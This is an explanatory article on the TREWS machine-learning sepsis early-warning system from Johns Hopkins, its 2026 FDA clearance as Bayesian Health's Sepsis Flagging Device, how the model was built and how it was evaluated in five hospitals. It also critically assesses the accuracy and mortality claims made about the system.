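# The Johns Hopkins AI sepsis early-warning system and its FDA clearance

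## Sepsis, early warning and what was cleared in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device for sale. This machine-learning software continuously reads a hospital's electronic health records (EHRs) and displays a notice when an adult patient may have sepsis or may develop it within 24 hours. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. The software is derived from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University researchers developed and Johns Hopkins hospitals began using in 2018.

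Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health, the company that sells the software, announced the clearance on 12 May and claimed that the system detects sepsis hours earlier than doctors do and cuts deaths by nearly 20%. The two claims rest on separate 2022 studies of TREWS, but Bayesian Health (2026) credited both underlying figures, a lead of 5.7 hours and an 18% lower chance of dying in hospital, to a single paper. The company said the 18% depends on clinicians acting on the alert in time. The clinical evidence in the FDA's summary comes from a third study, which measured how accurately the device flags sepsis and produced no figures on deaths.

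### What the FDA decided

Clearance is a narrower decision than approval. The FDA approves a device only after a premarket approval application, the usual route for the highest-risk class, in which the maker must show with its own evidence that the product is safe and effective. Bayesian Health instead took the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In its decision letter, the FDA (2026) found the device substantially equivalent to its predicate, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which allows Bayesian Health to sell it. The FDA did not find that the device saves lives, and the 510(k)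 route did not require the company to run a trial that could have shown this. The FDA received the application on 6 March 2025, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database, so the review took almost 14 months.

A doctor uses the ImmunoScore once, on a patient who is already suspected of having sepsis and for whom a blood culture has been ordered. The score draws on 22 measurements. The Sepsis Flagging Device runs on every adult from arrival in the emergency department or admission to the end of the stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It draws on 115 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and earlier illnesses, and makes a new prediction within an hour of new data. The device produces a flag that reads "Sepsis Risk High" and a summary of the factors that may have contributed. Clinicians are not to base a diagnosis on the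 flag alone.

The FDA cleared the Sepsis Flagging Device, a commercial product descended from TREWS, the system that Johns Hopkins put into its hospitals. Suchi Saria, who led the research on TREWS, founded Bayesian Health and is its chief executive. *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, identifies TREWS itself as the cleared product. Researchers measured deaths and lead time with TREWS, and those results apply to the cleared device only to the extent that the software and the way hospitals use it have stayed the same.

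### What happens in sepsis

Almost any infection can lead to sepsis. It most often begins in the lungs, urinary tract, skin or gut, and bacteria usually cause it, though influenza and fungi can too. Sepsis differs from an ordinary infection in how the patient's own body reacts. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) describe an early surge of both inflammatory and anti-inflammatory responses in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, along with disturbances of the circulation, nerves, hormones, clotting and the way cells produce energy. Organs begin to fail, although few of their cells die even in severe cases.

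At least 1.7 million US adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave it for hospice care, according to *About Sepsis*, a public summary from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One in three adults who die in a US hospital had sepsis during the stay, though it did not necessarily cause their death. These are the current official figures, but they come from a study covering 2009 to 2014. Most cases start before the patient reaches hospital, and between a quarter and a third of patients had seen a healthcare provider in the week before admission. Some of those visits may have been chances to catch the illness sooner.

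Sepsis is hard to catch because its early signs, such as fever, a fast heartbeat, shortness of breath and confusion, have many other causes. An injury or an inflamed pancreas can provoke much the same bodily response without any infection. Earlier definitions required an infection plus at least two of the four criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): an abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate or white blood cell count. Singer and colleagues abandoned SIRS as a test for sepsis for two reasons. Many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever having an infection, and in Australia and New Zealand, one in eight intensive-care patients with an infection and new organ failure did not meet them.

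Their replacement, Sepsis-3, centres on organ dysfunction. No clinical test directly measures a "dysregulated" response, so the task force used organ dysfunction as a proxy and measured it with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Each of six organ systems receives 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24.

| Organ system | Measurement | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
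| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in the blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air breathed (mm Hg) | 400 or more | Below 300 | Below 100, with breathing support |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | 150 or more | Below 100 | Below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | 2.0–5.9 | Above 12.0 |
| Circulation | Mean blood pressure, or drugs to support it | 70 mm Hg or more | Low-dose dopamine, or any dobutamine | High-dose dopamine, epinephrine or norepinephrine |
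| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 10–12 | Below 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | Below 1.2 | 2.0–3.4 | Above 5.0, or under 200 mL of urine a day |

On this definition, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if the infection raises the score by 2 points or more. The starting score counts as zero unless the patient already had organ problems. Small changes can be enough. For example, someone with pneumonia whose platelets fall to 130 and whose creatinine rises to 1.5 gains one point for each and would qualify. Yet about 10% of general hospital patients with a suspected infection and a score of 2 or more die. The death rate is above 40% in septic shock, where patients need drugs to keep their blood pressure up and have raised blood lactate even after enough fluid.

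*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) has since introduced SOFA-2, the score's first update in 30 years. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) still use the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline.

### How much an hour is worth

The case for early warning depends on early treatment, above all with antibiotics. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's current *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* set time limits that vary with how sick the patient is and how sure the doctor is of the diagnosis. Antibiotics should ideally start within an hour of recognition for confirmed or possible septic shock, and for probable or definite sepsis without shock. If sepsis without shock is only possible, doctors have up to three hours from the first suspicion to investigate. The guideline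 panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all these limits as "very low".

The rating is low because nobody can ethically assign septic patients to wait for antibiotics. Researchers mostly compare patients who happened to get them sooner or later, and those patients differ in other ways. When such a difference affects the outcome and can be mistaken for the effect of the treatment, it is called confounding. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* gives an example. At one study site, patients with probable sepsis and a high risk of shock got antibiotics after a median of 1.7 hours, and 23.2% of them died in hospital or went into hospice care. For patients with probable sepsis and a low risk of shock, the figures were 2.8 hours and 5.0%. Doctors treat the sickest patients fastest, so these numbers alone could make prompt treatment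 look dangerous.

After adjustment for severity, the relation reverses. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) analysed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals in New York, where the state requires hospitals to follow a sepsis protocol. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death in hospital. The association was similar for the whole initial bundle of blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, and mortality was about 3 percentage points higher among patients whose bundle was completed at six hours than among those whose bundle was completed within one. The association appeared stronger in patients receiving drugs to raise their blood pressure. A hidden difference between the groups could still explain the result, but the researchers calculated that it would have to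 be at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and multiply the odds of death by more than 1.35.

Bayesian Health's announcement gives a steeper figure, a drop in survival of as much as 7.6 percent for each hour of delay. This matches a result that Kumar published in 2006. According to *Sepsis Stewardship*, a review of antibiotic treatment, Kumar's 2,154 patients were all in septic shock. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an hour's delay on patients who do not yet look ill, the group the company says its device is for. Another review, *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients*, also reports the clearest benefit of early antibiotics in patients with shock and a weaker association in those without it.

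*Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a more recent study of 29,647 adults, examined whether the symptoms patients arrived with could explain the apparent benefit of early treatment. Fever before arrival and stomach or bowel symptoms did affect how soon patients got antibiotics, but after adjustment for these symptoms, timely treatment was still associated with lower 30-day mortality. There is therefore good reason to want earlier recognition, but it is much less certain how many deaths are prevented by treating patients a given number of hours sooner. Treating on suspicion also carries risks, since needless antibiotics can harm the kidneys, cause *Clostridioides difficile* infection of the bowel and encourage resistant bacteria.

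### When does sepsis begin?

A claim to detect sepsis hours early needs a defined start time, but sepsis has no clear moment of onset. Laboratory confirmation of an infection can take up to three days, and cultures are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases that doctors treat as sepsis. The guideline panel warns against using any single test to rule sepsis in or out. It classifies cases as definite, probable, possible or unlikely, and a patient's classification may change as results arrive.

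Researchers who work from hospital records need a rule for deciding when sepsis began. Singer and colleagues count an infection as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and then antibiotics within 72 hours, or antibiotics and then a culture within 24 hours. Researchers then look for organ dysfunction from up to 48 hours before that point to up to 24 hours after it. Other analysts have tried periods as short as three hours on either side. Such a rule is workable, but it makes doctors' behaviour part of the definition, so a patient whom nobody suspected, cultured or treated is not counted. In the study for the FDA, physicians instead reviewed the records afterwards and judged when sepsis had begun.

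Lead time is the time between an alert and the moment when clinicians otherwise recognised or treated the sepsis, so it depends on which moment is chosen. Suppose a patient arrives at 8 am with failing kidneys, the software raises an alert at 10 am, a doctor orders blood cultures at noon and a nurse gives antibiotics at 4 pm. The lead time is two hours if measured to the cultures and six hours, the more impressive figure, if measured to the antibiotics. Both are correct, even though the alert came two hours after the first sign of organ failure.

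### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Hospitals used rules to screen for sepsis long before machine learning. Nurses can calculate a score such as the National Early Warning Score from routine observations, and the 2026 guideline recommends such scores for screening. The same few measures describe the accuracy of any screening method.

Sensitivity is the share of true sepsis cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves unflagged. The FDA's summary has other names for its versions, positive and negative percent agreement, which suit a comparison with the later judgement of physicians. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true sepsis, and for the nurse or doctor who has to respond to them it is probably the measure that matters most. Unlike the other two it depends directly on prevalence, the share of all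 patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A hypothetical tool with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% monitors 10,000 hospital encounters (an encounter is one emergency visit or admission). At a prevalence of 3%, roughly that in the FDA study, 300 encounters involve sepsis and 9,700 do not. The tool correctly flags 255 of the 300 and wrongly flags 970 of the 9,700. Of the 1,225 flagged encounters, 255 are true cases, so the PPV is only about 21%, even though the tool classifies about 90% of all encounters correctly.

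Suppose the same tool watches only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, and 30% of them have it. It finds 2,550 of 3,000 cases and wrongly flags 700 of the other 7,000 patients, so the PPV rises to 78% with no change to the software. Neri Cohen, a physician at Bayesian Health, gave the prevalence of sepsis as 2 to 4 percent in acute care and 20 to 40 percent among patients who get the traditional diagnostic tests. The arithmetic supports the company on this point, since a high PPV is much harder to achieve when a tool screens everyone than when doctors use it only on patients they suspect have sepsis. For half its flags to be right at 3% prevalence, the invented tool would need a specificity of about 97.4%. Its makers could get closer to that by raising the alarm threshold, but the tool would then miss more of the 300 patients who have sepsis.

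A monitor that runs throughout a stay can flag the same patient several times, so its positive predictive value can differ depending on whether individual flags or flagged encounters are counted. High sensitivity does not by itself mean early detection, because a flag may count as a success even if it appears after the doctor has started antibiotics.

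## Building the model, 2015 to 2018

TREWS grew out of TREWScore, a research model that Henry, Hager, Pronovost and Saria (2015) presented in *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock*. TREWScore had a narrower purpose than the later hospital system: it estimated which intensive-care patients would go into septic shock. The researchers ran it only on old records. Hospitals already had automated alerts for patients in severe sepsis or shock, but the Johns Hopkins team wanted a warning early enough for doctors to prevent the shock.

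The data came from MIMIC-II, a public database of anonymised records from patients treated in the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2007. The team selected 16,234 patients aged 15 or over, about 14% of whom went into septic shock. The team's definition of septic shock predates Sepsis-3. A patient had to meet two SIRS criteria, have a suspected infection and a failing organ, and then have a systolic blood pressure below 90 mm Hg for at least half an hour despite adequate fluids. The researchers counted an infection as suspected if the record contained a diagnosis code for infection or a note that mentioned sepsis or septic shock.

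### How TREWScore calculated risk

TREWScore is a product of supervised learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. The researchers took the measurements available at each point in a patient's stay and labelled them with the number of hours left until shock. They then fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for analysing the time to an event:

λ(t | X) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ)

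Here λ(t | X) is the hazard, the risk that shock begins at time t in a patient with measurements X. The baseline λ₀(t) is the same for everyone and changes only with time. To adjust it for an individual, the model multiplies each measurement by a learned weight β, adds up the results, and multiplies the baseline by the exponential of the sum. If the weight for heart rate were 0.02 per beat per minute, a patient whose heart rate was 30 beats per minute higher than another's, with everything else equal, would have a hazard exp(0.02 × 30), or about 1.8, times as high.

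The researchers started with 54 candidate features and used the lasso to select 27. The lasso penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes the least useful ones to exactly zero. Most of the 27 were direct measurements, such as systolic blood pressure, breathing rate and blood urea nitrogen. Others were based on medical experience, including the SOFA score and its components, the SIRS criteria, and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure.

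Treatment makes the outcomes harder to label. If a patient with failing organs receives half a litre of fluid and never goes into shock, either the fluid prevented it or the patient would not have gone into shock anyway, and nobody can tell which from the record. A model that counted all such patients as safe would underestimate the danger to others like them. The Cox model can handle these patients because the only outcome information it needs is that shock had not begun by the time of treatment.

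Patients who went into shock despite receiving fluid were harder to handle because the fluid may have delayed the shock. A patient treated at hour 10 who went into shock at hour 30 could have done so at any time in between without treatment. The team therefore made 100 copies of the training data and, in each copy, drew a plausible untreated onset time for each of these patients. It then fitted a model to each copy and averaged the 100 risk estimates.

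### What TREWScore achieved

To test the score, the researchers fixed the weights and replayed the records of 3,053 patients they had set aside, recalculating the risk whenever new data appeared. They counted a patient as identified if the score crossed the threshold at any time before shock. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who went into shock had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. At the threshold they reported, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 67%. The median warning came 28.2 hours before shock, and a quarter of the warnings came less than 10.6 hours before it. More than two-thirds of the identified patients crossed the threshold before they had any sepsis-related organ dysfunction, a median of 7.4 hours earlier.

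The team compared TREWScore with two methods that hospitals already used. The Modified Early Warning Score, which gives points for breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and alertness, had an AUC of 0.73. A routine screening rule required two SIRS criteria, a suspected infection, and either low blood pressure or high blood lactate. This rule had a sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 64%. TREWScore found more cases than the rule did, with slightly fewer false alarms. TREWScore was first to identify 61% of the patients who went into shock, and the screening rule was first for 22%.

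TREWScore also identified 99 more patients before organ dysfunction than the rule did, an increase of 58.6%. This is partly because the rule requires low blood pressure or high lactate. Both are signs that the circulation is failing, so the rule will seldom produce an early warning.

False alarms are a more serious weakness. Among the test patients whose outcome was clear, 455 went into shock and 2,556 did not. At the reported threshold, TREWScore would correctly flag about 387 and wrongly flag about 843, so 31% of its alerts would be correct. These were intensive care patients, 15% of whom went into shock. If only 2% of patients went into shock, about 5% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

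The 28 hours run from TREWScore's flag to the onset of shock. The researchers did not measure when doctors first suspected sepsis, so the figure cannot show how far ahead of them TREWScore was. A third of the patients who did not develop shock also crossed the threshold, so some of the very early flags were probably luck.

### From research score to hospital software

Johns Hopkins deployed TREWS, a different model from TREWScore. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review by Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021), instead describes TREWScore as running throughout the hospital system and alerting clinicians. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study by Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), the developers built TREWS from five years of records from three hospitals. TREWS predicts sepsis in general, not only septic shock, and covers emergency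 departments and ordinary wards as well as intensive care.

Using TREWScore in live care was harder than testing it on past records. Some of its features relied on diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign after discharge. Staff also measure ward patients far less often than intensive-care patients, sometimes drawing blood only once a day. The Boston records were at least eight years old when the 2015 paper appeared, and sepsis care had changed. The paper called for tests at other hospitals and a study of whether the score would change doctors' decisions. It also warned of alarm fatigue, in which staff begin to ignore a system that alerts them too often.

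### Deciding which past patients had sepsis

Developers need a list of past sepsis cases to train a detector or measure its accuracy, but the available definitions of sepsis differ. In *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping* (2019), Henry, Hager and colleagues proposed a way to produce such a list. "Phenotyping" here means using a computer rule to find patients with a given condition in stored records. They started from the Adult Sepsis Event, the criteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to count cases. Their version identifies patients with signs of suspected infection and new organ dysfunction within 48 hours of each other. It discounts organ dysfunction that another condition explains, such as the high creatinine that a patient on long-term dialysis has every day or the high bilirubin that someone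 with cirrhosis may have without any infection.

The researchers applied the method to 233,252 encounters at three Maryland hospitals between 2014 and 2018. When physicians reviewed cases that the rule had labelled as sepsis, they agreed with 79% of them. Another 9% had a billing code for sepsis although the reviewers had not confirmed it. The team then compared its rule with others, using billing codes as the yardstick:

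| Rule | Share of encounters with a sepsis billing code that the rule found | Share of the rule's cases that had a sepsis billing code |
|---|---|---|
| EHR-based sepsis phenotyping | 91% | 32% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 75% | 29% |
| SEP-1, Medicare's measure of sepsis care | Comparable to 91% | 12% |
| Sepsis-3 | Comparable to 91% | 7% |

Billing codes are an unreliable check, because hospitals often fail to code sepsis, especially when it is less severe. The low figures in the last column therefore do not mean that two-thirds of the new rule's cases were wrong. The difference between the rules is more informative and suggests that discounting other illnesses removes many false cases.

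In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, a preprint on the system's use in hospitals, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) also used this phenotyping rule to decide which patients had sepsis, and then counted how many of them TREWS had flagged. So several of the same people designed both the detector and the standard for judging it. The physician review gives that standard some independent support, but it covered cases that the rule had found, so it cannot show how many the rule missed.

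### Gaps, varieties and unfamiliar patients

A live system has to estimate risk from whatever the record contains at that moment. The simplest way to fill a gap is to reuse the last value, but a lactate result from this morning is a poor guide to the current state of a patient who has worsened since noon. Soleimani, Hensman and Saria offered a more careful method in *Scalable joint models for reliable uncertainty-aware event prediction* (2018), one of the works that Henry and colleagues cite for the TREWS prediction method. It uses Gaussian processes to estimate a range of plausible curves through the measured points. The range is narrow just after a blood test and widens as the result ages. The "joint" model estimates these curves and the timing of the event together, so the uncertainty in its risk estimate reflects uncertainty about missing values.

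That uncertainty can also determine whether the system sends an alert. Two patients might both have an estimated risk of 60%, one based on a full set of recent tests and the other on two old readings. The 2018 method weighs the harm of a late warning against the harm of a wrong one, and it makes no prediction either way while the evidence is too uncertain.

Sepsis also varies from patient to patient. Pneumonia may first appear as falling oxygen levels and a urinary infection as falling blood pressure, but a Cox model like TREWScore applies the same weights to everyone. The developers of TREWS used a method that finds several forms of sepsis in the data without anyone defining them in advance. They also adjusted the alerts for other illnesses, for the same reason as in the phenotyping. A heart attack or heavy bleeding can cause low blood pressure and a fast pulse, and a detector that ignores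 these other causes will raise many false alarms.

The preprint on hospital use names two further techniques, suppressing untrustworthy alerts and making the model reliable when it moves between hospitals. Both address the problem that a model can give a precise number for a patient unlike any in its training data. Developers can check for this by refitting the model to slightly different samples of past patients. If the new patient's risk estimate varies widely between versions, the data do not support it, and the software can withhold the alert.

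Moving a model between hospitals is difficult because records reflect local habits as well as illness. If doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only for patients who worry them, a model trained there could learn to treat the ordering of the test as a sign of danger. It would then raise frequent false alarms at a hospital where nurses order the test for everyone with a fever. Developers can reduce this risk by favouring relationships that should hold anywhere, such as the link between falling blood pressure and shock. The preprint covers all these techniques in one sentence and does not report how much each contributed to accuracy.

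### What goes into the score

The deployed version of TREWS drew on laboratory results, vital signs, clinicians' notes, earlier procedures, the patient's medical history and medications other than antibiotics.

Excluding antibiotic orders matters because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model with access to those orders would learn that they predict sepsis and would score well on old records, but in practice many of its alerts would give doctors no new information.

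Even with the exclusion, TREWS still depends partly on doctors' suspicions. A note may say that the doctor is worried about sepsis, and the presence of some tests can show the same concern. Henry and colleagues also report that the system learns from clinicians' behaviour over time to improve its predictions.

### When an alert appears

Every hospital ran TREWS with the same model parameters, but each had its own threshold, the score at which the software would flag a patient. Before each launch, the team ran the model on the hospital's past records and chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 80%. The designers accepted that the system would miss about one sepsis case in five in order to have fewer false alarms. Even at the same sensitivity, a hospital where sepsis is harder to tell from other illnesses would have more false alarms.

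A description of the system published by Medical Xpress (2022) attributed its accuracy partly to how it accounts for each health system's unique characteristics. The preprint describes more modest tailoring, in which the threshold varied by hospital but the model stayed the same.

Clinicians and the quality and safety team at the first hospital, a 285-bed community hospital, told the developers early on that they wanted to be able to verify a warning at the bedside. The developers therefore held back each alert, even when the score was high, until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This gave up much of the early warning that had distinguished TREWScore, which had identified most of its patients before any organ failed. Henry and colleagues argue that clinicians would probably have rejected warnings they could not check, and then lost trust in the system. This is plausible, but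 rests on interviews with 20 clinicians who used only the version with the delay.

In a hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman with long-standing kidney disease arrives in the emergency department at 2 pm with a fever. Her first blood test shows a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. TREWS gives this result little weight because her record contains similar values going back years, though a simple rule might count it as kidney failure. At 4 pm a nurse enters a heart rate of 112 and a breathing rate of 26. The patient's score crosses the hospital's threshold, but no alert appears because she has no new sign of organ dysfunction.

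At 5.10 pm the laboratory reports a platelet count of 85,000 per microlitre, down from 220,000 at her last visit. The software recalculates the score, which is still above the threshold, and now counts the fall in platelets as a sign of organ dysfunction. An icon appears beside her name in the patient list. The hospital's previous sepsis alert would have interrupted the doctor with a pop-up window. Waiting for a sign of organ dysfunction has delayed the alert by 70 minutes, but the doctor now has an abnormal result to look at.

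When the doctor clicks the icon, a page lists the measurements in the model and marks the most influential ones with a star. The software chooses them by replacing each value with the average for all patients and recalculating the risk. If an average platelet count would lower this woman's score more than any other change, the platelet count gets a star. The star shows what most affected the score, which may not be what is making her ill. The doctor can then confirm that she has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more results arrive.

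Before switching on alerts at a new hospital, the team ran the system in the background and monitored how many alerts it would have produced. The first hospital began using TREWS in its emergency department in November 2017. The developers continued to refine the model and the workflow there until March 2018, when they extended TREWS to all inpatient units.

### Origin and funding

The project began with REWS, a prototype that preceded TREWScore. Saria's group described it in 2014 after discussions with clinicians. In 2017, at least three years into the research, Saria lost a nephew to sepsis, which gave her a personal reason to bring the work into hospitals.

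The National Science Foundation and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation helped fund both TREWScore and the later work on TREWS. Google and Johns Hopkins's engineering school also helped fund TREWScore, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped fund TREWS.

The 2015 paper listed no competing interests. By July 2021, when Henry and colleagues posted their preprint on TREWS, Johns Hopkins had a licence agreement with Bayesian Health that entitled the university, Henry and Saria to a share of the revenue. The university and Saria also each owned part of the company.

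## First use in five hospitals, 2018 to 2020

TREWS started at Howard County General in Columbia, Maryland. Four other hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system followed over the next 13 months: Suburban Hospital in October 2018, Bayview Medical Center in February 2019, Johns Hopkins Hospital in April and Sibley Memorial Hospital in May. Bayview and Johns Hopkins Hospital are academic hospitals, and the other three are community hospitals.

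Henry and colleagues studied how clinicians at all five hospitals used the system through March 2020. They posted the study as a preprint in 2021 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They started each hospital's study period only once alerts were active in every unit, so the study covers 24 months at Howard County General but only 11 at Sibley.

Each hospital introduced TREWS in three steps. A team of local clinicians and developers first explained the tool to staff, looked for colleagues who would champion it and checked that it suited how the units worked. A small group of users then piloted it. Finally, the team activated the alerts in the emergency department and all inpatient units. After that, the developers and clinical leaders used weekly emails to track how many alerts had appeared and how staff had responded.

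At Howard County General, which switched off its old rule-based alert, the developers also attended staff meetings, met individual users on request and added a feedback button to the software. Few hospitals that buy an alert system get this much attention from its developers, and Henry and colleagues acknowledge in their interview study that such a warm reception may not be typical.

### What clinicians saw and could enter

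TREWS sent no pop-ups or pager messages, and clinicians could keep working without responding to the icon. In its 2022 announcement of the results, Bayesian Health said hospitals using the commercial version could link the flags to pagers, phones or other ways of reaching the right clinician.

The TREWS page in the patient's record showed the measurements behind the alert, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and of death, and the sepsis treatments the patient had already received. It had separate sections for a nurse's assessment, the evaluation and managing treatment. A nurse could review the alert first and escalate it if the patient had signs of a new or worsening infection or an altered mental state. Only a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, could enter the evaluation and place orders.

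Confirming or dismissing an alert meant judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. The hospitals did not require a response, so the response rate is more informative than it would be for an alert that blocks the screen until someone closes it.

### How many cases TREWS flagged

TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591 (6.7%), an average of about 13 a day at each hospital. Henry and colleagues applied their phenotyping rule to the records and identified 9,805 encounters with sepsis (2.1%). TREWS had flagged 8,033 of these, a sensitivity of 82%, which was close to the 80% the team had aimed for when it set the thresholds. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers cautioned that performance could change under different alert settings.

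Clinicians evaluated 89% of the flagged encounters, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The researchers cite earlier studies in which clinicians responded to 6% to 45% of alerts, or hospitals needed dedicated staff to handle them. At the Johns Hopkins hospitals, 1,965 clinicians entered at least one evaluation. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the encounters they evaluated.

The table below combines the clinicians' entries with the later classification by the phenotyping rule. The preprint gives the totals and the sepsis counts, and the remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

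| | Sepsis according to the rule | No sepsis according to the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Flagged and evaluated, but not confirmed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Flagged but never evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Never flagged | 1,772 | 436,056 | 437,828 |
| All encounters | 9,805 | 459,614 | 469,419 |

By this standard, 25% of the flagged encounters were true sepsis, and TREWS left about 95% of the encounters without sepsis unflagged. This is a good result for a tool that screens everyone at a prevalence of 2%. The table also shows that clinicians confirmed a TREWS flag in only 55% of the sepsis encounters. In more of the remaining cases, clinicians disagreed with a correct flag than TREWS failed to raise one.

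Some public accounts misreported these figures. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* described the AI as "accurate nearly 40% of the time" in 82% of sepsis cases. This wrongly combines two separate measures, since the 82% is a share of sepsis cases and the 38% is a share of evaluated alerts. In its 2026 announcement, Bayesian Health attributed the 82% and the 89% to a study of 764,707 encounters with 17,538 cases of sepsis, but both figures come from the smaller set of 469,419 encounters.

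### What a confirmation means

Bayesian Health cited physicians' confirmation of one in three cases as evidence of accuracy. But clinicians had already seen an alert when they confirmed it, and could also see the estimated probability of sepsis and the measurements that had most influenced the score. An independent diagnosis would require a doctor to judge the patient without knowing whether the software had raised an alert.

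Almost half of the confirmations (5,256 of 10,644) were for encounters that the phenotyping rule did not count as sepsis. Some of these may have been real cases that the rule missed, and others may have been wrong alerts that clinicians agreed with, but the counts cannot show how many there were of each. The comparison is also slightly uneven because clinicians had to decide at the time, while the rule could use the whole record.

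Confirming an alert was also partly a decision about treatment, because it was tied to starting the standard bundle of sepsis care, which can include a large volume of fluid. Henry and colleagues suspected that clinicians might dismiss alerts for patients with heart failure, kidney disease or chronic lung disease because so much fluid could harm them. The data contained no clear sign of this, but a clinician could dismiss an alert for this reason without having ruled out sepsis.

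The phenotyping rule is not fully independent of the alerts either, because it relies in part on orders that indicate a suspected infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders can help classify the patient as a sepsis case, and the alert then counts as a correct detection. This could inflate the measured sensitivity. The rule is still the better of the two for comparing TREWS with other products, such as the sepsis model from Epic, a maker of EHR software. Such a comparison should start from the 25% in the table, not the 38%.

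### Did confirmed alerts bring faster treatment?

To study treatment, the researchers included only sepsis patients for whom the alert could have made a difference. The alert had to appear after the patient had been placed in the emergency department or on a ward and before any antibiotic order, and the patient had to receive antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. This left 3,775 patients.

When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time from the alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for the other patients (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00). Clinicians had dismissed the other patients' alerts, confirmed them after more than three hours or never addressed them, as Smith explains in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, an article for the American Medical Association. The 1.85-hour figure is adjusted for the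 patient's age, symptoms, severity and other illnesses, the time of day, how busy the unit was and the clinician's experience with TREWS. Without these adjustments, the difference was 1.90 hours.

All 3,775 patients had an alert, so the 1.85-hour difference does not measure how much faster hospitals treat sepsis with TREWS than without it. Doctors' own judgment also confounds the comparison. A doctor who believes that a patient has sepsis will tend to both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, so the two groups would have received antibiotics at different times even if the alert had influenced nobody. Adjusting for how ill the patients were does not remove this problem, because two doctors can reach different conclusions about equally ill patients.

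Henry and colleagues also compared the 3,035 patients whose alert a clinician evaluated within three hours, whatever the clinician concluded, with the 740 whose alert nobody evaluated in that time. The median time to an antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter in the first group. This smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of a prompt response because it depends less on what the doctor believed, although clinicians who responded quickly may also have been quicker in other ways.

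One bias would instead make the benefit of responding look smaller than it was. A doctor could notice the icon and treat the patient at once without ever opening the TREWS page, and that patient would count as one whose alert went unanswered. This cannot have happened very often, because 89% of alerts were eventually evaluated.

Healthcare in Europe's *Early detection of sepsis with the help of AI* reported that patients with a timely confirmation received antibiotics 1.85 hours earlier. However, the researchers reported the result as time to the antibiotic order, and a nurse still has to give the drug after it is ordered. They did not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics because they had no accepted way to do so. This gap matters because many confirmations were for patients whom the rule did not class as septic.

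The 82% sensitivity includes some patients whom doctors were already treating when the alert came. TREWS flagged 8,033 sepsis encounters, but fewer than half qualified for the analysis of treatment. In the rest, the alert came before the patient had a bed, a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, or the patient received no antibiotics in the following day.

### Who responded, and who dismissed real cases

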